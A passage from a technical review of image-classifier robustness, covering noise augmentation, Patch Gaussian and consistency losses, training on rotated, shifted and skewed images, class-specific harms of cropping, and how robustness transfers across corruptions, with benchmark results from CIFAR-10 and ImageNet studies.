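The first part penalises steep outputs. The second can be negative, so an algorithm that minimised this expression directly could lower it without limit by making the output curve sharply. Bishop showed that the second part drops out at the minimum when σ is small. There, a flexible enough network outputs nearly the average of the targets for each input, so the differences y − t cancel on average. (The published formula halves the second part, which doesn't affect the argument.) This leaves a penalty on the squared slopes, a form of Tikhonov regularisation. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) repeats the derivation and concludes that training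 favours functions that are flat around the training points.

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. For two classes, let a be the gap between their scores and y the probability of the first class. Bishop's result then becomes a penalty of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,y(1-y)\,\lVert\nabla a\rVert^2$$

For the same slope, an image with a probability of 0.5 adds 25 times as much penalty as one with 0.99. A network can reduce the penalty by making the score gap larger or less steep. Either change increases the ratio of gap to slope, which sets the safe distance in the margin bound, so to first approximation noise training pushes the decision boundary away from the training images.

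### Why the approximation fails for strong noise

The Taylor expansion uses only the loss's behaviour at the clean image, but noise with σ = 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 5.5. Suppose the loss is zero until an image has moved 0.2 towards a rival class, then rises by 10 per unit of distance. The slope and second derivative are both zero at the clean image, so the formula predicts no increase in loss from noise. The true average increase is about 0.000004 at σ = 0.05, 0.17 at σ = 0.2 and 0.79 at σ = 0.4. Many networks are piecewise linear, and strong noise constantly moves images from one linear piece to another, changing the slope in ways the approximation leaves out.

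*Adding noise to the input of a model* (Rifai, Glorot and colleagues, 2011) derives the higher-order terms that Bishop's approximation leaves out. For Gaussian noise, the next term grows as σ⁴, so doubling σ multiplies it by 16 but the main penalty by only 4.

Exact results for strong noise exist for simpler models. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) proves that, in its model, training on very many noisy copies of each example matches training without noise but with a weighted penalty on squared weights and a new activation function (the non-linear step between layers). The new activation function makes sense because averaging a sharp bend over noise rounds it off. For the large networks in current use, the effect of strong noise has to be measured in experiments.

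### How many training images need noise?

A small share can be enough if the test images have the same noise. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, trained ResNet-18, a medium-sized convolutional network, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used three perturbations at three strengths:

| Perturbation | Mild | Moderate | Strong |
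|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, share of pixels | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Gaussian blur, width in pixels | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

For each combination, they altered 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training images and repeated every experiment ten times. They then tested the networks on clean images and on images with the perturbation.

Networks trained only on clean images scored about 25% under the strongest salt-and-pepper noise. When 10 to 20% of the training images had this noise, accuracy rose to about 91%. On clean images, networks trained on the strongest noise scored about 91%, and those trained on the mildest scored about 92%. Training on blurred images raised accuracy under the strongest blur from about 20% to above 80%. Most of the improvement came from altering the first 5 or 10% of the training images.

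Ten percent of the training set is 4,500 images, and the network trains on each of them 100 times. So few noisy images are enough, likely because the network still learns what a frog or a truck looks like from the clean images and needs the noisy ones only to learn to ignore the noise.

Salt-and-pepper noise may also be easy for a network to ignore, because it leaves most pixels intact. Changing 20% of the pixels in a mid-grey image to black or white is a perturbation of the same L2 size as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.22. Yet a larger network that Ford and colleagues trained and tested on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25 reached only 62.2% accuracy. The L2 size of a perturbation is therefore a poor guide to how well training can compensate for it.

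The tests always used the same perturbation at the same strength as training, so they don't show how the networks would perform on weaker, stronger or different noise. It is also unclear how much training on blur lowers clean accuracy. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues write that clean accuracy stays around 92% after training with mild blur, while networks trained with the two stronger blurs "drop around 20%". This could mean a fall of 20 points or a fall to 20%, and they don't state which share of blurred images it applies to. Either way, training on blur can lower clean accuracy far more than training on salt-and-pepper noise does.

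### Choosing the noise strength

Rusak and colleagues found that the choice of σ matters a great deal. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and continued its training with noise, trying nine strengths. The best was about σ = 0.5, stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. With this setting, average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%. (The benchmark's three noise corruptions account for part of the gain.)

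They also measured how much noise it takes to cause an error, by drawing a random noise pattern for each test image and scaling it up until the network misclassified the image. After training on noisy images, the median length of the noise required rose from 39.0 to 74.8. Across the image's 150,528 pixel values, the typical change per value rose from about 0.10 to 0.19.

The best noise strength for training depends on the images. On CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues compared training noise with a maximum σ of 0.1 and 0.4. Average accuracy on the corruption benchmark was 76.3% without noise, 81.2% with the weaker noise and 74.7% with the stronger noise. The signal-recovery formula suggests that image size is a reason. A CIFAR-10 image has 49 times fewer pixel values than an ImageNet image at the usual size, so each part of an object covers fewer pixels and averaging cancels less of the noise.

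It is less clear whether σ should vary during training. Rusak and colleagues compared a fixed σ of 0.5 with a random choice among the five strengths used in ImageNet-C, from 0.08 to 0.38. Overall accuracy on ImageNet-C was almost the same (49.4% and 49.2%), and the fixed strength did better on corruptions other than noise. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis, 2021) argues for varying σ, because a network may otherwise memorise one strength. On CIFAR-10, the paper's network, trained with σ drawn between 0 and 0.2, scored 90.1% on the benchmark's Gaussian noise. An existing method with σ fixed at 0.1 scored 87.4%, even though it averaged its predictions over ten noisy copies of each test image. These results may not conflict, because half of the training images in Rusak and colleagues' experiment were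 clean, so even the network trained with a fixed σ saw more than one noise level.

The proportion of clean training images may also explain why studies report different losses in clean accuracy. When Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet from scratch, clean accuracy fell from 75.9% without noise to 75.5% with σ up to 0.1, 74.2% with σ up to 0.4 and 72.4% with σ up to 0.8. When Rusak and colleagues trained with σ = 0.5, it fell by only 0.2 points. But they also used a different network, already trained on clean images, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of leaving half the images clean.

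### Adding noise to part of the image

In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid the loss of clean accuracy by adding noise only inside a randomly placed square. Their method, Patch Gaussian, lies between ordinary noise training and Cutout, which replaces a random square with a uniform colour. With a very large square, the noise covers the whole image. With a small square and very strong noise, the noise hides the square's content, much as Cutout does. On CIFAR-10, they chose squares 25 pixels wide and σ up to 1.0. Squares can extend past the edge of the 32-pixel image, so on average they cover about 40% of it.

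| Clean accuracy | Ordinary training | Cutout | Noise on whole image | Patch Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 96.8% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.4% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| ResNet-200, ImageNet | 78.6% | 78.6% | 78.7% | 78.7% |

Patch Gaussian avoided the loss of clean accuracy that whole-image noise caused on CIFAR-10, and halved the loss for ResNet-50. The larger ResNet-200 lost no clean accuracy with whole-image noise at the weak setting selected, σ up to 0.1. With σ up to 0.2, its clean accuracy fell to 78.1%.

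This comparison depends partly on how they selected the settings. They chose those with the best accuracy in noise among networks above a minimum clean accuracy, 96.5% for the Wide ResNet. No network trained with whole-image noise reached that minimum, so for that method they reported the setting with the highest clean accuracy. The weakest noise they plotted had σ up to 0.1, and weaker noise might have reduced clean accuracy less.

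An experiment on locating objects in photographs compares the two methods more directly, because both performed equally well in noise. Under noise with σ = 0.25, models trained with whole-image noise and models trained with Patch Gaussian both had a standard detection score of 26.1, compared with 11.6 for ordinary training. On clean photographs, training with whole-image noise lowered the score from 33.2 to 29.3, while Patch Gaussian raised it to 34.2.

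To explain the difference, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues added wave patterns of different widths to images and measured how each network responded. Networks trained with whole-image noise filtered out fine patterns in their first layer, as the penalty for linear models would suggest. They also did badly on images that contained only fine detail. Patch Gaussian networks kept fine detail in the first layer, probably because they needed it for the clean part of each training image. Even so, fine noise had fairly little effect on their final answers.

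On ImageNet, leaving some whole images clean during training seems to work at least as well as Patch Gaussian. Rusak and colleagues list an accuracy on ImageNet-C of 49.4% for their own network and 43.6% for Patch Gaussian, with clean accuracies of 75.9% and 76.0%. Their network had the advantage of starting from a trained one.

### The gap between training images and new images

Noise training doesn't reduce errors in noise to zero, even at the exact strength used for training. Ford and colleagues measured accuracy on noisy versions of the training images and of new images:

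| Dataset and noise strength | Noisy training images | Noisy test images | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% | 5.2 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% | 22.4 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% | 37.2 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.1 | 89.0% | 73.9% | 15.1 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.4 | 78.3% | 65.2% | 13.1 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.8 | 65.2% | 54.0% | 11.2 |

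The CIFAR-10 network scored 99.9% on its noisy training images at σ = 0.15, although the noise was fresh every time. Fresh noise stops a network from memorising exact pixel values, but the network could still have memorised the images and recognised which one lay under the noise. For two known images separated by a distance of 5, the lowest possible error in telling them apart is Φ(−2.5/0.15), which is effectively zero. Recognising a new frog in the same noise is harder because it requires features that frogs share, and fine features become unreliable as the noise grows.

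On ImageNet, stronger noise lowered both training and test accuracy. It also slightly narrowed the gap between them, which was 15.6 points for a network trained and tested without noise, probably because the network couldn't memorise ImageNet's more than one million images under heavy noise. More varied training images should therefore help on CIFAR-10, although some remaining errors may be unavoidable because the noise has destroyed information.

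The errors are spread across many images. For about 40% of test images, a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested at σ = 0.1 misclassified at least one in a thousand noisy copies.

### Training for equal outputs

In ordinary noise training, the network only has to give a noisy image the correct label. A consistency loss also compares the network's outputs for the clean and noisy versions and penalises any difference. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis minimise

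$$L(x,y)+\lambda\,D\big(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x+\varepsilon)\big)$$

where L is the usual loss on the clean image with label y, p(x) is the list of class probabilities, and λ sets the weight of the second term. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two lists are equal:

$$D(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

If noise changes the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.5 + 0.1 log 0.25 = 0.23. A network could make the divergence zero by giving every image the same output, but the first term of the loss prevents this because it penalizes wrong predictions.

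For small noise, the divergence averages

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_k p_k\lVert\nabla\log p_k\rVert^2$$

With two classes, this equals Bishop's penalty for cross-entropy. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis state more generally that the expression is σ²/2 times the trace of the loss's second derivative. Strictly, this requires scores that are linear in the pixel values near the image, as they are within each piece of a piecewise linear network. Weak noise then has the same effect in both methods except for the factor λ, which lets researchers adjust the penalty's size separately from σ.

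They compared the methods on ResNet-18, averaging three training runs. Tiny-ImageNet contains 64 by 64 images:

| | Ordinary training | Noise, labels only | Noise, consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 94.3% | 91.6% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 48.1% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 75.8% | 67.8% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise | 21.4% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, clean | 59.1% | 51.3% | 56.0% |
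| Tiny-ImageNet, Gaussian noise | 22.0% | 38.0% | 39.9% |

The consistency loss recovered more than half of the lost clean accuracy on all three datasets and raised accuracy in noise. These gains may not all come from comparing outputs. The consistency method calculated its main loss on clean images, while the labels-only version trained on noisy images throughout. The consistency method also used λ = 0.2 or 0.3, so its penalty for weak noise was only a fifth to a third as large. A labels-only network trained on a mixture of clean and noisy images would be a fairer comparison.

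Consistency losses also work with other perturbations. AugMix makes two altered copies of each image by mixing operations such as rotations, skews and changes in the number of grey levels. Its loss measures how far the probabilities for the clean image and each copy are from the average of all three. This treats the three images alike, whereas the Kullback–Leibler loss measures how far the noisy output is from the clean one.

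### Robustness during ordinary training

Some robustness to noise and other corruptions appears early in training on unaltered images, then fades. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, followed a ResNet-18 through ordinary training and compared its internal responses to clean and corrupted versions of the same images. In the first layers, the two sets of responses were most alike early on and grew less alike as training continued, but the deeper layers showed no such decline.

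They tried two ways of preserving the early state. One freezes the first layers early in training while the rest continue to learn. The other resets the first layers to an earlier state partway through training and then changes them only slowly. For ResNet-50, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 42.5% with freezing and 43.1% with resetting. Both results are well short of the 49.4% that Rusak and colleagues achieved by training on noise, but neither method required noisy images.

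The explanation that early layers first learn something robust and then lose it is less certain. Yang and colleagues froze the layers at different points from epoch 0 to epoch 40, where an epoch is one pass through the training set. Freezing earlier gave slightly better robustness. At epoch 0 the layers still have their random starting weights, so they can't have learned anything. Part of the benefit may come from preventing the first layers from adapting to fine detail, which whole-image noise training also discourages.

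Freezing and resetting can also lower clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues combined each of them with five common training methods, including AugMix and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by 1.9 to 2.6 points in nine of the ten combinations and rose by 0.1 points when freezing was combined with AugMix.

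## What does training on rotated, shifted and skewed images change?

Training on randomly rotated and shifted images makes a classifier about as accurate on such images as on upright ones, as long as the angles and shifts stay within the range used in training. It helps much less when the angle and shift are chosen to be the worst for each image. After this training, about two in five CIFAR-10 images and two in three ImageNet images still have at least one combination of angle and shift that the network misclassifies. Searching for harmful combinations during training reduces these errors further. Training on skewed images seems to have similar effects, though few experiments test skew alone. The main drawbacks are lower accuracy on unaltered images when the training range is wide, and lower accuracy for some categories even when average accuracy rises.

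### Random rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues gave each training picture a new random rotation and shift each time it was used. They used the same ranges as in their tests, up to 30° and roughly 10% of the picture's width, and also trained some networks on wider ranges of up to 40° and 13%. The table shows accuracy on clean pictures, under one random combination of rotation and shift, and under the worst of the 775 combinations in their grid. The last two rows are for networks trained with worst-of-ten, a different method explained later in this section.

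| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | Random | Worst | ImageNet clean | Random | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Standard, without random crops | 90.3% | 54.6% | 1.9% | 70.8% | 59.1% | 16.5% |
| Random settings, up to 30° | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Random settings, up to 40° | 88.8% | 91.2% | 61.7% | 66.2% | 67.6% | 33.9% |
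| Worst of ten, up to 30° | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |
| Worst of ten, up to 40° | 91.0% | 92.1% | 71.2% | 74.6% | 71.4% | 50.2% |

In Engstrom and colleagues' results, training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 56 percentage points, although their introduction calls the gain marginal. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the same training raised worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 95.8%.

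The networks trained on random settings were slightly more accurate on transformed pictures than on clean ones, probably because almost every training picture was missing part of a corner or blurred slightly by interpolation.

On ImageNet, training with random settings lowered clean accuracy by ten points and raised worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 points. The gain was small partly because clean accuracy fell. Of the pictures that each network classified correctly when upright, the network with standard training classified about 41% correctly under all 775 settings, compared with about 50% for the network trained with random settings.

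The training recipe may also explain part of the lost accuracy on clean images, if the random rotations and shifts replaced the usual random crops instead of being added to them. Under the worst shift without rotation, the network trained on random rotations and shifts scored 45.7%, close to the 45.2% of the network trained without the usual crops and far below the standard network's 60.4%.

### One bad setting in 775

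If the network misclassifies a picture at just one of the 775 settings, that picture counts as a worst-case failure, even though the network is right at 99.9% of the settings and ten random tries would find the error only about 1.3% of the time.

The CIFAR-10 network trained on random settings makes an error at about 9% of random settings. Its worst-case accuracy is 58.9%, meaning that it classifies 58.9% of pictures correctly at all 775 settings. The errors therefore come from the other 41% of pictures, which fail at roughly 22% of settings on average. Some of them fail far less often. Ten random tries found an error for only 20% of all pictures, so such a test usually misses about half of the vulnerable ones.

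The angles that cause errors are also scattered. Engstrom and colleagues found that a network may classify a picture correctly at one angle, wrongly a few degrees further on, and correctly again after that. Even a grid of test settings therefore misses some errors. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) reports that the worst-case accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network fell from 70.4% to 68.3% when the grid grew from 775 settings to 7,500.

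### Why following the slope fails

Engstrom and colleagues also searched for harmful angles and shifts by following the slope of the loss, as searches for pixel changes do, taking 200 small steps from a random start. On networks with standard training, it found far fewer errors than ten random guesses did:

| Accuracy under each search | Following the slope | Worst of ten random settings | Worst of 775 |
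|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

The loss rises and falls many times as the angle and shifts change. Gradient ascent stops at the nearest peak, which is often too low to change the classifier's prediction. Trying ten random combinations of angle and shifts is more likely to find a high loss, because they cover more of the range. On MNIST, the loss has fewer peaks but large flat regions with no gradient to follow. Searches over pixel values rarely have this trouble, since they tend to reach similarly high losses from different starting points.

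One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Yang and colleagues trained was 89.9% accurate when a gradient-based search chose the image transformations, but only 69.7% accurate when a grid search chose them.

### Training on the worst of ten random settings

Trying all 775 settings at every training step would take far too long, so Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random settings for each picture and trained only on the one with the highest loss. Each step of this worst-of-ten training needs ten forward passes to compute the scores, instead of the usual one, and one backward pass to compute the adjustments, which makes it roughly six times slower than ordinary training.

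Compared with training on one random setting, this raised worst-case accuracy from 58.9% to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.9% to 52.8% on ImageNet. It also improved random-case accuracy on both datasets, and clean accuracy on ImageNet stayed at the level of standard training. (If the two ImageNet networks differed in their use of random crops, the search accounts for only part of that 20-point gain.)

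Yang and colleagues found that drawing twenty settings instead of ten raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point, but made training take about three times as long.

They got more out of a consistency penalty like the one used in noise training. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with the same limits of 30° and 3 pixels:

| Training | SVHN clean | SVHN worst | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 worst |
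|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.5% | 18.9% | 92.1% | 9.5% |
| One random setting | 94.0% | 82.6% | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| One random setting, with penalty | 96.2% | 90.7% | 89.3% | 73.5% |
| Worst of ten | 96.0% | 90.4% | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| Worst of ten, with penalty | 96.1% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 77.5% |

Training on a single random setting with the penalty gave slightly better worst-case accuracy than worst-of-ten training without it, and took much less computation. Yang and colleagues chose the penalty's weight by worst-case accuracy on the test images, which slightly favours the penalised networks, but the penalty helped over a wide range of weights.

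Their best CIFAR-10 result, 78.9%, came from combining a penalty with transformation settings found by gradient-based search, even though that search is a poor way to test a classifier. This is probably because training only needs settings that are harder than average, while a test has to find the few that make the classifier fail.

A network with built-in symmetry still needs to be trained on rotated images. On CIFAR-10, a network with built-in quarter-turn and mirror symmetry had a worst-case accuracy of 16.9% after standard training and 71.6% after training that included random rotations.

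On SVHN, most of these methods also raised clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues prove that robustness to rotations and shifts need not reduce clean accuracy, given unlimited data and a flexible enough network. They divide all pictures into sets whose members are transformed versions of each other, and assume that every member of a set has the same correct label. A classifier can then give the whole set the same answer without losing accuracy. This argument doesn't apply to pixel changes of limited size, because one picture can lie within the limit of several others that have different labels.

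House numbers appear at many angles in ordinary photographs, so training on rotated images also helps with clean test images. Objects in CIFAR-10 are mostly upright, which may be why accuracy on its clean images fell.

### Voting over transformed copies

Engstrom and colleagues also tried a method that leaves training unchanged. The software makes several copies of each picture with extra random rotations of up to 15° and shifts of up to 5%, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. This multiplies the classification time by the number of copies.

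Voting works if the failing settings are isolated. Suppose only two answers are possible and errors on different copies are independent. If the network errs on 20% of the settings around the received picture, a vote among nine copies is wrong only 2% of the time. If it errs on 60%, the vote is wrong 73% of the time. A network that handles transformed pictures badly should therefore gain little from voting, and its clean accuracy should suffer:

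| Network | Clean, without and with voting | Worst case, without and with voting |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6%, 80.4% | 2.8%, 7.9% |
| CIFAR-10, random settings up to 30° | 90.0%, 92.7% | 58.9%, 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten up to 40° | 91.0%, 93.4% | 71.2%, 81.5% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0%, 73.2% | 31.4%, 40.2% |
| ImageNet, random settings up to 30° | 66.0%, 72.4% | 32.9%, 44.5% |
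| ImageNet, worst of ten up to 30° | 76.1%, 74.9% | 52.8%, 56.5% |

Training on randomly rotated and shifted images lowered the networks' accuracy on unmodified images. Voting over the predictions for slightly rotated and shifted copies of each image also recovered 6.5 points of this lost accuracy on ImageNet. Voting helps because the copies resemble the training images more than the original does.

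Another approach is to straighten the picture before classifying it. Yang and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the rotation and shift. Worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 83.1% when they subtracted the estimate from the true transformation and applied only the remainder to the original picture. A real system receives only the transformed picture and has to transform it again, which adds more blur and black border. Accuracy was 44.9% in a test that included this second transformation.

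*Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees* (2026) tries several orientations of each MNIST digit and keeps the one with the highest confidence score. This greatly improved accuracy on strongly rotated digits but lowered it on upright ones, because a wrong orientation sometimes scored higher than the correct one.

### Skewed images

Training usually combines skew with other augmentations. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), for example, builds its augmentations from nine standard operations, including horizontal and vertical skew. The effect of training on skew alone is therefore hard to find in published results.

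Mu and Gilmer measured it on MNIST. They took a small convolutional network with 99.2% clean accuracy and continued its training either on one perturbation or on a mixture of 31:

| Test perturbation | No augmentation | Training on that perturbation | Training on all 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skew | 97.7% | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| Rotation | 93.7% | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Rescaling | 96.0% | 99.4% | 97.5% |
| Shift | 56.3% | 99.1% | 96.9% |

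Skew did the least damage of the four, and training on it removed about two thirds of the errors, while training on the mixture removed only about a fifth. The table gives accuracy on a fixed set of altered digits, not under the worst skew for each digit. The results also depend on the strengths chosen, so they don't prove that skew is inherently easier to handle than shift.

The worst-case evidence that includes skew uses a score from *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015). The score is calculated by transforming an image in small steps until the classifier's answer changes, adding up the L2 sizes of the steps, and dividing the total by the L2 size of the original image. The steps are added up because the direct L2 distance between, for example, a white line and its shifted copy stops growing once the two no longer overlap.

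Fawzi and Frossard applied the score to shifts, rotations and rescaling, but not to skew. They tested a support vector machine, an older type of classifier with no built-in tolerance for shifts. On MNIST, training it on transformed digits raised its score by around 50%, above that of a small convolutional network trained without augmentation.

*Geometric robustness of deep networks* extends the score to all affine transformations, including skew. Its test took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10 and continued training it on one of three sets of pictures. After one more pass through the training set, the scores were:

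| Extra training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.13 |
| Original pictures | 1.10 |
| Random affine transformations | 1.55 |
| Affine transformations that change the answer | 1.78 |

The random transformations had the same typical strength as the harmful ones, so the difference between 1.55 and 1.78 comes from choosing harmful directions. Training on the harmful ones also made errors under strong random transformations much rarer and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.6%. But the method finds its transformations by following the slope, so the scores probably overstate robustness. The test combined all affine transformations, so it can't separate the effect of skew from that of rotation, shift and rescaling.

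Similar training may help on medical images. *Data Augmentation with Manifold Exploring Geometric Transformations for Increased Performance and Robustness* (2019) used it to classify skin lesions and tumours in mammograms, and reported higher accuracy on the original test images and greater robustness to random affine transformations.

### How far does the invariance reach?

Robustness to rotation fades outside the training range, and the voting results on MNIST give indirect evidence of this. If an adversary rotates a digit by 30°, voting can rotate a copy further, to 45°. Voting slightly lowered worst-case accuracy for the network trained on random settings up to 30°, from 95.8% to 95.3%, but raised it for the one trained up to 40°, from 97.0% to 97.7%. The networks trained on the worst of ten settings showed the same pattern.

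Accuracy can collapse at large angles when a classifier is trained without rotated pictures. In *S2P-Net* (2026), a small convolutional network learned to recognise four kinds of object, such as nuts and washers, from three upright pictures of each. It failed badly on pictures rotated between 120° and 210°, but recovered to 70.6% accuracy at 270°. The exact curve is uncertain because there were only 68 test pictures, so each one changes the accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

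The invariance also depends on the fill in the empty corners, as mentioned earlier. Engstrom and colleagues measured by how much on CIFAR-10, and also trained networks on a random mixture of black and mirrored corners:

| Fill used in training | Worst case, black corners | Worst case, mirrored corners |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 59.9% | 40.6% |
| Mirrored | 41.5% | 54.0% |
| Both | 57.0% | 52.6% |

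A network trained with one way of filling the empty border lost 12 to 19 points of accuracy when tested with the other, even though the angles and shifts were the same, so some of what it had learned was specific to the artificial border. A tilted camera produces no such border, so these accuracies may not carry over to photographs taken at a tilt.

Training on a wider range of rotations would avoid failures at large angles, but it can lower accuracy on images rotated less or not at all. Engstrom and colleagues tested classifiers on rotations of up to 30° and found that training on rotations of up to 40° instead of 30° raised worst-case accuracy by 2 to 3 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the wider range raised it by 1 point with random settings and lowered it by 2.5 points with worst-of-ten training. Training on every orientation also lowered clean accuracy slightly in the comparison on 100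 ImageNet categories described earlier.

Training on rotated examples can reduce accuracy much more for three-dimensional shapes. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) tests networks that classify objects represented as sets of points in space. Training one network on a much wider range of rotations about all three axes lowered its accuracy from 95.0% to 84.7% on clean data, and from 87.3% to 72.0% when noise was added to the points.

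### Harm to particular classes

Augmentation can raise average accuracy while lowering it for some categories. The best evidence concerns random resized cropping, a standard part of ImageNet training. It keeps only a random part of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of the area, changes that part's proportions slightly, and enlarges it to full size. This both shifts and rescales what is shown.

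Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained 20 ResNet-50 networks at each of several minimum crop sizes. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. The effect persisted when they reused the networks' features to identify plants and animals in another dataset, where accuracy on one category fell from 70% to 30%.

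Cropping consistently lowers accuracy in only a few categories. For 4.5% of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, Balestriero and colleagues could reject, with 95% confidence, the hypothesis that cropping had raised ResNet-50's accuracy. The share was 1.0% for a vision transformer and 0.1% for a small ConvNeXt. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) compared pairs of networks, one trained with cropping and one without, and found that an average of 12.3% of categories did worse with cropping. But only 17 categories did worse in more than 70% of the comparisons, so much of the 12.3% is probably chance variation between training runs. Balestriero and colleagues also found uneven effects from penalising large weights, so the harm isn't specific to augmentation.

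Many of the apparent errors are also reasonable answers. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, rescored the predictions with improved labels that allow several correct answers per picture. For the 50 most affected categories, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 5 points to 1. As cropping got stronger, the networks' accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 63% to 47% by the original labels, but by the improved labels it was highest with the strongest cropping. However, 37 categories still lost more than 4 points with the improved labels.

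Kirichenko and colleagues trace the remaining losses to overlap between categories. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, yet its training label is still "car", so the network learns to label pictures from the separate category "wheel" as "car". About half of the confusions they examined were between closely related categories, such as "frying pan" and "wok", and about a tenth were between unrelated ones, such as "bath towel" and "pillow". They saw similar confusions with RandAugment, a common mixture of operations that includes rotations and skews.

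This explains why an obvious remedy fails. Balestriero and colleagues had stopped cropping the categories that lost accuracy, but leaving wheels uncropped does nothing about the cropped cars. Kirichenko and colleagues instead cropped less strongly in the 50 categories that increasingly attracted wrong answers:

| Cropping during training | All categories | 50 most affected | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
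| Down to 8% of the picture | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Down to 60% | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for categories that lost accuracy | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Milder for categories that attract errors | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The method improved accuracy on the affected categories about half as much as milder cropping for every category would have, and overall accuracy hardly changed. It used validation images to choose both the categories and the crop sizes, so the gain may be smaller on new images.

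Some systems already decide by category whether to add rotated images. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) looks for manufacturing defects by comparing each product with a few normal examples. It adds rotated examples for only two of its 15 categories, hazelnuts and screws, because their normal photographs already show them at arbitrary angles.

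## Does training on one kind of perturbation protect against others?

Training on one perturbation usually protects against others that change a picture in a similar way, and much less against the rest. A classifier trained on Gaussian noise handles other noise and many kinds of blur better, but becomes worse at recognising objects in fog or at low contrast. Training on a varied mixture of alterations helps against more kinds of perturbation, but it helps less when the test corruptions look unlike anything in the mixture.

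Ford and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet-C with an Inception v3 network, trained on Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.4. The accuracies are averages over the five severities:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Impulse noise | 38.0% | 66.4% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Pixelation | 42.8% | 51.8% |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% |
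| Changed brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Changed contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

Twelve of the 15 corruptions could be tested. Accuracy rose by 28 points on the three kinds of noise, but only from 46.4% to 49.4% on average over the other nine. Noise training lowered accuracy on some corruptions, and the loss grew with severity, from 2 points in the mildest fog to 11 in the thickest. On CIFAR-10, training with noise of σ up to 0.1 lowered accuracy at the most severe contrast setting from 85.7% to 19.4%.

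### What saving the pictures as JPEG files does

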